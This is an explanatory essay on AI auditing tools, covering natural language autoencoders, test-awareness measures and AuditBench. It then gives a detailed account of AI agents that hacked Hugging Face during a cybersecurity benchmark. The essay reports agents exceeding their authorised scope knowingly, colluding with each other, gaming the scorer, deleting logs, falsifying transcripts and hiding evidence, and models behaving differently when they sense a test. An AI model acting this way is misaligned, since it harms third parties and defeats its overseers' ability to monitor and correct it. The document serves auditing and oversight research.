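Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the model with 52 quirks, this time using an AI agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor. The agent had to explain the root cause of the model's behaviour. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), it succeeded in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts when it had an NLA but no training data. Without an NLA, it succeeded in less than 3 per cent, even with other interpretability tools.

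This is a large relative improvement, although the agent still failed in at least 85 per cent of attempts. It also addresses the weakness of the 2025 game, where the only team without training data failed. The researchers also trained the NLA on general text that did not include the incriminating documents. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then found descriptions of the model's activations that mentioned known errors in reward models.

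The test conditions also matter, because the NLA's two halves started as copies of the misaligned model and their weights already contained traces of the documents. The researchers also chose a layer just before the model's midpoint because earlier work had found a feature for reward-model errors there. Descriptions from a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned individual quirks but not reward models. An auditor without that earlier finding could easily pick the wrong layer.

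The grading also helped. The researchers found that an earlier scoring guide gave too little credit to reports relying on evidence from inside the model, so they changed it and calibrated the new version on 22 hand-marked reports. The correction seems reasonable, but it makes the success rates hard to compare with older ones.

An agent with all of the model's training data did better with an NLA than without one. An agent with only the early training data, which contained the documents, often found them almost immediately by searching for "reward model", and the NLA gave it no benefit. NLAs mainly helped agents connect a quirk to the reason behind it, and did little to increase the number of quirks they found.

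### Models that recognise a test

Before releasing a model, Anthropic puts it in simulated situations where it could do something harmful. In one, the model learns that an engineer named Kyle is going to replace it and is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 declined to do so without mentioning any suspicion that the situation was staged. But the NLA's description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

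Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how common this was by taking 50 random tokens from each response and counting the response as test-aware if any of the 50 descriptions mentioned a test. The table gives some of the results.

| Setting | Descriptions indicated a test | Model wrote that it was a test |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with a chance to do damage | 16% | Never |
| SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark | 26% | Near zero |
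| Real use of claude.ai, from users who allowed training on their data | Under 1% | Near zero |

The NLA measure was above 5 per cent on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never wrote that it was being tested.

Nobody can directly observe whether a model recognises a test, so the researchers checked whether the measure moved as expected. It rose when they steered the model towards representing a test and fell when they steered it away. They also rewrote the prompts in eleven evaluations to look more like real requests, and the measure fell or stayed the same in every one, though several differences were small enough to be noise. They do not treat the percentages as exact. On the blackmail test, the NLA measure was lower than the rate at which the model openly wrote about being tested, probably because the 50 randomly chosen tokens often missed the relevant passage.

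These results weaken a counterfactual test, because the auditor's reruns are themselves an artificial setting. Suppose a lending agent in real use refuses 70 per cent of applicants from a listed postcode and 40 per cent of otherwise identical applicants from elsewhere. Suppose also that it recognises 80 per cent of an auditor's reruns as tests and ignores the postcode in those cases. The auditor would then measure a refusal rate for listed postcodes of

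0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 70% = 46%

against 40 per cent elsewhere. The real gap of 30 points would look like a gap of 6, which 50 matched pairs could easily miss.

A model may recognise a test and still behave normally, so the descriptions alone do not show that the auditor's result is wrong. Šekrst and Geld also argue that the underlying activation might represent only the artificial style or layout of the prompts. This makes little difference to the auditor, because the rerun is misleading if an artificial layout changes how the agent treats postcodes, whether or not the agent represents the rerun as a test.

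An auditor can make the agent less likely to recognize a test by rerunning real applications with their complete saved context instead of inventing applicants. Measuring the agent's test awareness on both versions of each application also helps, since the edit might make one version look less natural. An auditor with access to the activations could also steer the agent away from representing a test and see whether the postcode gap widens.

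### Objections to the descriptions

An NLA's descriptions often contain false statements. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA for Opus 4.6 named a particular source that the passage did not mention. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a study by outside researchers, found that 64 per cent of that NLA's claims about broad themes fit the text, but only 28 per cent of its claims about names and 24 per cent of its claims about details did.

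Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They recommend relying on themes, especially those that recur at several tokens, because recurring claims were more often true, and they suggest confirming important findings by another method. Their figures are for claims about the input text, which anyone can check against the original. An auditor cannot check claims about the model's reasoning this way, and those claims may have a different error rate.

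Critics' deeper objection is to what the training rewards. Šekrst and Geld argue that a successful rebuild shows only that the text contained enough information to identify the activation. A description could do this without explaining what the activation represents, just as a library's shelf mark identifies a book without describing its contents. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an early experiment by Slava Chalnev, who developed the same idea independently. His descriptions could be matched to the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time, but linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

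*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested how much the starting descriptions matter. Its researchers trained two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. One started from Claude's normal descriptions of text, and the other from descriptions that Claude had deliberately filled with falsehoods. After full training, the two were almost equally good at rebuilding activations:

| Starting descriptions | Final FVE | Plausible claims after initial training | Plausible claims at the end |
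|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

Further training made the normal NLA's descriptions less accurate even as its rebuilds improved, possibly because a few true details carry most of the information. Even the false descriptions usually quoted the last word correctly, and an NLA that started only from the paragraphs about the last word still reached an FVE of 0.67.

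*How robust are natural language autoencoders* also added a sentence to every starting description saying that Carthage must be destroyed. Training did remove this sentence completely within 100 rounds, presumably because a sentence that never varies cannot help to distinguish one activation from another. An irrelevant opinion is therefore less dangerous than a false statement that varies with the text. The experiment used a small model and less data than Anthropic's, and the Opus 4.6 NLA made far fewer false claims, so the exact rates probably do not carry over.

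Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had already tested whether their NLAs hid information in odd wording. Paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering them or translating them into French made the rebuilds only slightly worse, so the information seems to lie in the meaning of the text. This is a good answer to the worry about a secret code, but it doesn't show that the descriptions are true. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that in an artificial setting with known right answers, the two halves of an NLA consistently came to depend on false wording. However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims generally harmed the rebuild more than deleting false ones, although the pattern was too noisy to verify individual claims.

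One partial remedy is to reward accuracy directly. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, added a short final training phase that used another model to reward true claims about the text and penalise false ones. This made the checkable claims substantially more accurate, but it still leaves claims about the model's reasoning unchecked. When they applied the reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of qualifications. Mossing also worked on the original NLA paper, so this remedy comes from within the same research programme.

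False positives are hard to count for the same reason. The NLA measure indicated a test in two of 50 transcripts of real coding work at Anthropic, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The researchers treat this 4 per cent as an approximate noise floor, but with so few transcripts the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 14 per cent. For a vaguer motive, such as a wish to avoid blame, there may be no set of transcripts in which an auditor can be sure it was absent.

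If a description omits something, that is not evidence that the model lacks it either. Each description covers a single token and layer, and some information may be impossible for a model to put into words. For example, a model trained to misbehave when it sees a secret trigger might be unable to describe the trigger even if a probe could detect it. Developers could also make the descriptions less reliable as evidence by rewarding models for harmless-looking ones. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, an outside commentary, warns that this would encourage models to satisfy whoever reads the descriptions. The same danger arises when a grader scores a chain of thought.

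Reading a description of every token would be too expensive. For a refused application with a 5,000-token transcript, the descriptions could run to 2.5 million tokens at a single layer, 500 times the length of the original. An auditor would have to select a few tokens, such as those just before the word "declined", and might miss the place where the manager's note had its effect. Probes and sparse autoencoders need much less computation to cover a whole transcript, and they probably leave less room for invented explanations because they perform only simple calculations on an activation.

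### Do these tools help across many models?

Anthropic's game used one model with one hidden objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B with 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's geopolitical interests or inventing citations about AI safety. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained each model not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method.

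An auditing agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess matched the hidden behaviour.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, with a helper model to write the openings | 58.0% |
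| Prompts that made the target write the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Forced openings for the target's replies, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Results from Petri, an automated program for testing behaviour | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools did not require access to activations. Tools that did require it helped with the easiest targets, which were models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession. Across five such tools, the average success rate on these models rose from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models with the stronger training against confession, success was three to four percentage points lower than with chat alone.

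The results varied widely by behaviour. One target criticised proposals to regulate AI only when the conversation turned to specific legislation. With chat alone, the agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs. A sparse autoencoder raised that to 8 runs, because it revealed features about AI governance that the agent then asked about. But forced openings with a helper raised it to 15. Another target gave only positive feedback to people from Anthropic, and none of the tools for inspecting the model's internals helped the agent find this.

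Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could reveal useful evidence without making the agent more successful. In one case, a model wrote fake solutions tailored to a programming test. The sparse autoencoder revealed features about programming competitions, but the agent asked only general questions about code and missed the behaviour. Steering a model towards honesty was counterproductive in many runs, because the model often confessed to faults it did not have. Auditors should therefore be particularly careful with confessions produced by altering a model's activations.

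AuditBench came out before NLAs, and the closest tool it tested was an activation oracle, a model that answers questions about another model's activations. The oracle was among the better internal tools on the easiest targets. A more capable auditing agent might also use the same evidence better. AuditBench's artificial behaviours may have been easier to find than ones that arise naturally. For a bank, the results still suggest trying varied prompts on a lending agent before paying for access to its activations.

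### From a concept to a reason

An auditor who finds the manager's note represented in an activation knows that the model read the note, but not whether it was the reason for the refusal. That depends on what the model would have done without the note, and the activation comes from a run that included it.

Bazzani and Mossing tested whether an NLA could answer that kind of question. They gave the model Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions in which a black square marked the right answer, followed by one in which it marked a wrong answer. When the model got the last question wrong, they asked it again without the misleading square to see whether the square had caused the mistake. They then tested whether a separate model could reach the same verdict from only the NLA's description of the activation at that square.

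Scores on this task stopped improving after the first 100 rounds of training, and the changes that made NLAs better at most other tasks did not help. Bazzani and Mossing also cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues in which several tools for reading activations, including NLAs, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done if the prompt had been different. If so, auditors will still need to rerun the decision, even with a better NLA.

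The tools can still help the auditor choose which rerun to try. In one investigation that Bazzani and Mossing describe, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview found a way to gain extra permissions on a computer and then removed the evidence. NLA descriptions presented the removal as an attempt to avoid detection. If an auditor found a similar description at the moment the import agent deleted its logs, the auditor would have a strong reason to rerun the task without the duplicated sales figures and see whether the agent still deleted the logs.

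Intervention can also separate reasons that no change to an application form could separate. Suppose a lending model has learned to refuse people from certain postcodes, and an auditor wants to know whether it is responding to flood risk or to the ethnic make-up of those areas. Changing the postcode changes both. With a probe for each, the auditor could leave the form alone and suppress one inference at a time:

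| Change to the activations | Refusals in 20 runs (invented figures) |
|---|---|
| None | 18 |
| Suppress flood risk | 17 |
| Suppress ethnic make-up | 6 |
| Suppress a random direction of the same size | 18 |

Results like these would be good but not conclusive evidence that the model's inference about ethnicity was driving its refusals. If flooding and ethnicity are correlated in the training data, the two directions may overlap, so suppressing one would partly suppress the other. The auditor should check that suppressing ethnic make-up leaves the flood-risk score roughly unchanged, and that the model can still assess ordinary applications sensibly.

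If suppressing ethnic make-up changed nothing, the auditor would have learned less, because the model might encode the same information at another layer or in a form that a linear probe cannot detect. Casper and colleagues argued that auditors could draw reassurance from finding no trace of a sensitive characteristic inside a model, but how much reassurance depends on how reliably the tool finds such traces when they exist. The auditor could test this by training a copy of the lending model to refuse people based on ethnicity and checking whether the same probe and intervention reveal it.

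## What did tracing reasons add in a real investigation?

In most experiments on tracing reasons, the researchers already know the answer because they planted the hint or trained in the hidden objective. Investigators did not have this knowledge in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI had been testing the agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified weakness and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages on an improvised board, and about 700 of those joined the attack. ExploitGym's developers meant every target to be breakable through its specified weakness, but they estimate that 30 to 40 per cent are not. The agents that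 started looking for ways to cheat usually had one of these impossible tasks.

### Terms and evidence

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI's offices, spread over three visits. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is Redwood Research's chief scientist. They took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 in free credits for its models.

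The two sides agreed on seven questions covering the models involved, their instructions, actions and reasoning, any concealment or collaboration, and whether the benchmark had contributed. OpenAI asked for the benchmark question and chose the period, 26 June to 13 July. The agreement excluded how training had produced the behaviour, whether the agents would have done anything worse, and whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

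The investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. Their private report quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of these quotations in the published version, which only paraphrases other passages. According to the published report, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted.

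By the end, the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and raw chain of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers.

OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it found by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators picked messages from the board at random, tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it, and found that most of the relevant activity was missing from the transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the investigators had roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity. It then supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had, chosen by a simpler search for agents that had used the board. This time the investigators found the exact action behind 93 of 100 random messages and the likely source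 of six more. Any auditor who receives records selected by a company could run a similar check if there is a second set of records to sample from.

### What the action logs showed

Hugging Face's forensic analysis counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised its own models were responsible. It locked the agents out on 13 July, which did not require knowing their goals. Wijk and colleagues relied on timelines from Hugging Face and OpenAI for some technical details of the attack.

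The motive was harder to establish from the agents' actions, which fit two explanations. The agents went after private datasets, some of which contained other agents' attempts at similar tasks. OpenAI initially said that they had broken in to steal solutions to the benchmark, but an agent that wanted to learn how such attempts were marked would have gone after the same datasets.

### Evidence for the motive

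Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer, the program that would mark their work, and less to steal answers.

The best evidence for this is the order of the messages. Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without breaking into the target, so they had little need to steal one. But they had also read the paper on ExploitGym and come to believe that the scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that had got the flag by a forbidden route. One agent warned its successor that the scorer was "STRICT_CAUSAL", meaning it would check how an agent had got its flag.

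The agents were wrong about this. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, and they could have got full marks by submitting the flags they already had. An investigator who had only the action logs and an accurate description of the scorer would have had little reason to suspect this motive. The agents' messages and reasoning revealed the false belief that made the attack seem useful.

The agents' efforts fit the same explanation. Between the evening of 9 July and the start of the attack, most of the activity on the board was about ways to fool the evaluation. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results only others could use. One agent with a large remaining budget hesitated to end its run for such an experiment, then decided "Sacrifice rational". An agent that cared only about finding its own answer would have had little reason to do this, although this one thought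 its chance of passing might already be close to zero.

The investigators also had a model label the motives that 100 agents expressed in their reasoning as they joined the attack, during the hour when recruitment peaked. An agent could have more than one motive.

| Motive expressed | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Getting information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution or records of other attempts | 89 |
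| Gaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Carrying out another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the agents must have expressed both leading motives, so these counts do little to distinguish the two. When the model had to label each agent with one main motive, it chose the scorer for about 60 per cent and solutions or other agents' records for about 30 per cent. The investigators had no time to check the labels carefully. They also say the two motives were often hard to tell apart, because an agent might want a record of another agent's attempt for reasons other than copying the solution.

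The labels would therefore be weak evidence that the agents wanted to understand the scorer rather than steal answers. The messages are stronger evidence because they show that the agents could already produce flags and believed that flags alone would not be enough. Many agents were also very confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution to steal.

Obedience to other agents is a weaker rival explanation, because the model found a direct assignment in only 25 cases. It may still have played a part, since one researcher noted that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain situations, and they may have taken messages on the board as instructions. Opportunism is harder to dismiss, because agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them and just hoped to find something worth sharing. The finding about the scorer describes what most of them hoped to learn, but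 they did not all follow one worked-out plan.

### Did the agents know the attack was out of bounds?

*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on investigating suspicious model behaviour, argues that a bad action does not prove that a model knowingly acted against its developer's wishes. Researchers who have looked closely at such cases have mostly found innocent explanations. The obvious one here would be that the agents thought a cybersecurity test allowed them to attack Hugging Face.

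Wijk and colleagues found strong evidence against this. In a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, agents often described their own or others' actions as unintended, and none concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope but carried on because "task impossible, peers doing it".

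A few agents held back. One refused to join the attack, and another avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's servers, though it kept using stolen credentials. When an agent asked the board whether it should email the owner of a private dataset, a second agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), and the first agent accepted the veto.

Across all the transcripts, only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and none did. Some decided that reporting the problem was not their job. Others saw no way to report it but did not look for one.

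### Consequences for blame and remedy

The evidence about the scorer suggests removing the impossible tasks and telling agents accurately how their work will be marked. If the agents had mainly wanted answers, OpenAI could have focused on keeping solutions out of their reach, but that would not have helped with agents that could already produce the flags. Both of the suggested changes are easy to make, but they address only what triggered this attack. Agents willing to hack another company to pass one test might do something similar to pass another, and the investigation did not cover how they had become willing.

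The motive is also a reason to place some of the blame on the design of the test, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, many of them on tasks that no permitted method could solve. It does not make Hugging Face's losses any less serious. Under the objective standard that Ayres and Balkin favour, OpenAI's responsibility would depend mainly on whether it took reasonable care, and little on whether the agents were looking for solutions or for information about the scorer.

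The agents knew they were breaking the rules, and this matters more for the remedy. If they had misunderstood their instructions, clearer wording might have prevented the attack, and whoever wrote the instructions would share the blame. But the instructions already said that only the specified weakness counted, and the agents discussed this limit at length while trying to get around it. OpenAI therefore needs controls that work even when an agent knowingly breaks a rule. An easy way to report misconduct might also help, although the agents' failure to look for one makes that less likely.

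Some useful controls do not depend on the agents' motive. OpenAI had deliberately switched off the filters that normally block hacking by GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. Assessing them was outside the investigation's scope, but Wijk and colleagues think the filters would probably have blocked many of the attack's actions.

### Limits of the evidence

About 95 per cent of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that the investigators could not query. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and said its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators therefore could not apply the causal test of intention, which would have meant telling new agents how the scorer really worked and seeing whether they still attacked.

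Without that test, the finding about motive depends on what the agents wrote and did. Their written reasoning is probably better evidence here than it would be for a single refused loan, because the attack took complicated planning. A search also found no evidence that agents shaped their reasoning to fool the scorer.

The records were incomplete and not entirely reliable. Agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts, apparently as small tests, and the investigators could not rule out subtler changes. The investigators estimate that the transcripts contain slightly over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. Many runs, including those of the attack's main coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because something outside the agents ended them. Nobody knows how those agents would have used information about the scorer, and seeing what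 they did with it could have helped to confirm the motive.

Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators spot-checked the work but expect that some errors remain.

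A less obvious problem was that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent submitted malicious code with a harmless-looking description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack were also GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but are not confident they would have caught any.

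These weaknesses especially affect the motive labels, which come from a model's unchecked judgements. The finding that agents knew the attack was out of bounds seems safer because it rests partly on direct quotations, and a reader biased in the agents' favour would be more likely to understate their awareness than to invent it. The small sample still makes it hard to say how many of the 700 knew.

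### Was the investigation independent?

According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, researchers and evaluators have worried that AI companies can influence outside reviews by restricting publication and controlling access to sensitive information. OpenAI had both kinds of control here. Some critics praised the investigators' work but would not call the report truly independent, partly because METR and Redwood depend on OpenAI's goodwill for access to future incidents.

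Wijk and colleagues concede part of this. They say that METR's work relies on good relationships with companies, and that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. These concerns affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They also changed the report's emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback, but stand by their substantive claims. They credit OpenAI with answering questions openly and supplying more data when asked.

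Their reply is more convincing about the evidence than about the scope. The investigators could check whether transcripts were missing and warn readers about important redactions, but they could not make up for the questions that the agreement excluded. Of these, the role of training is probably the most important for preventing another attack.

David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, has also criticized METR itself, questioning its ties to people and investors connected with Anthropic, as El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic* reports. METR says it accepts no money from the companies whose models it evaluates or from their employees, though the companies do give it free use of their models. The criticism has less force in this case because the investigators were examining one of Anthropic's competitors and published many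 of the agents' own words.

### Proposals for better access

On 28 July 2026, just before the investigation began, METR published a proposal for handling such incidents. METR wants AI companies to keep systematic records of misbehaviour by agents and to have independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the worst cases. Investigators would ask what motives drove the behaviour, how training and deployment had produced those motives, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. The Decoder lists the access METR thinks this would require, and the table compares that with the access Wijk and colleagues had.

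| Access in METR's July proposal | Access in the Hugging Face investigation |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | Could use GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Read complete transcripts or examine the test environments | Had most of the relevant transcripts for the main period |
| Interview staff | Spoke with nine researchers |
| Search training data for similar incidents | Training was out of scope |
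| Ideally, remove parts of the training data and see how behaviour changes | Training was out of scope |

METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. The Hugging Face investigation was the narrower kind.

In a post of 6 October, METR argued that companies should protect the tools they use to observe agents as carefully as any security-critical system, because AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. This goes further than making logs tamper-evident. Later that month, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

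Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had given six METR employees much the same access as its own risk assessment teams, including company computers, office space and internal tools. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic staff can share information with the six as they would with colleagues, except for customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture.

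METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed beforehand, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks they were justified. These terms are much stronger than those of the Hugging Face investigation, in which OpenAI could remove almost anything not already public.

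On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on what each assessment needs, the assessors can receive source code, training data, monitoring records and unfinished models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of chief executive Sam Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

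Apollo's part of the work would fill some of the gaps that the Hugging Face investigation left. A team of six will spend four months examining public and unreleased models, partly to find out whether training rewarded the models for working against their developers' intentions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.
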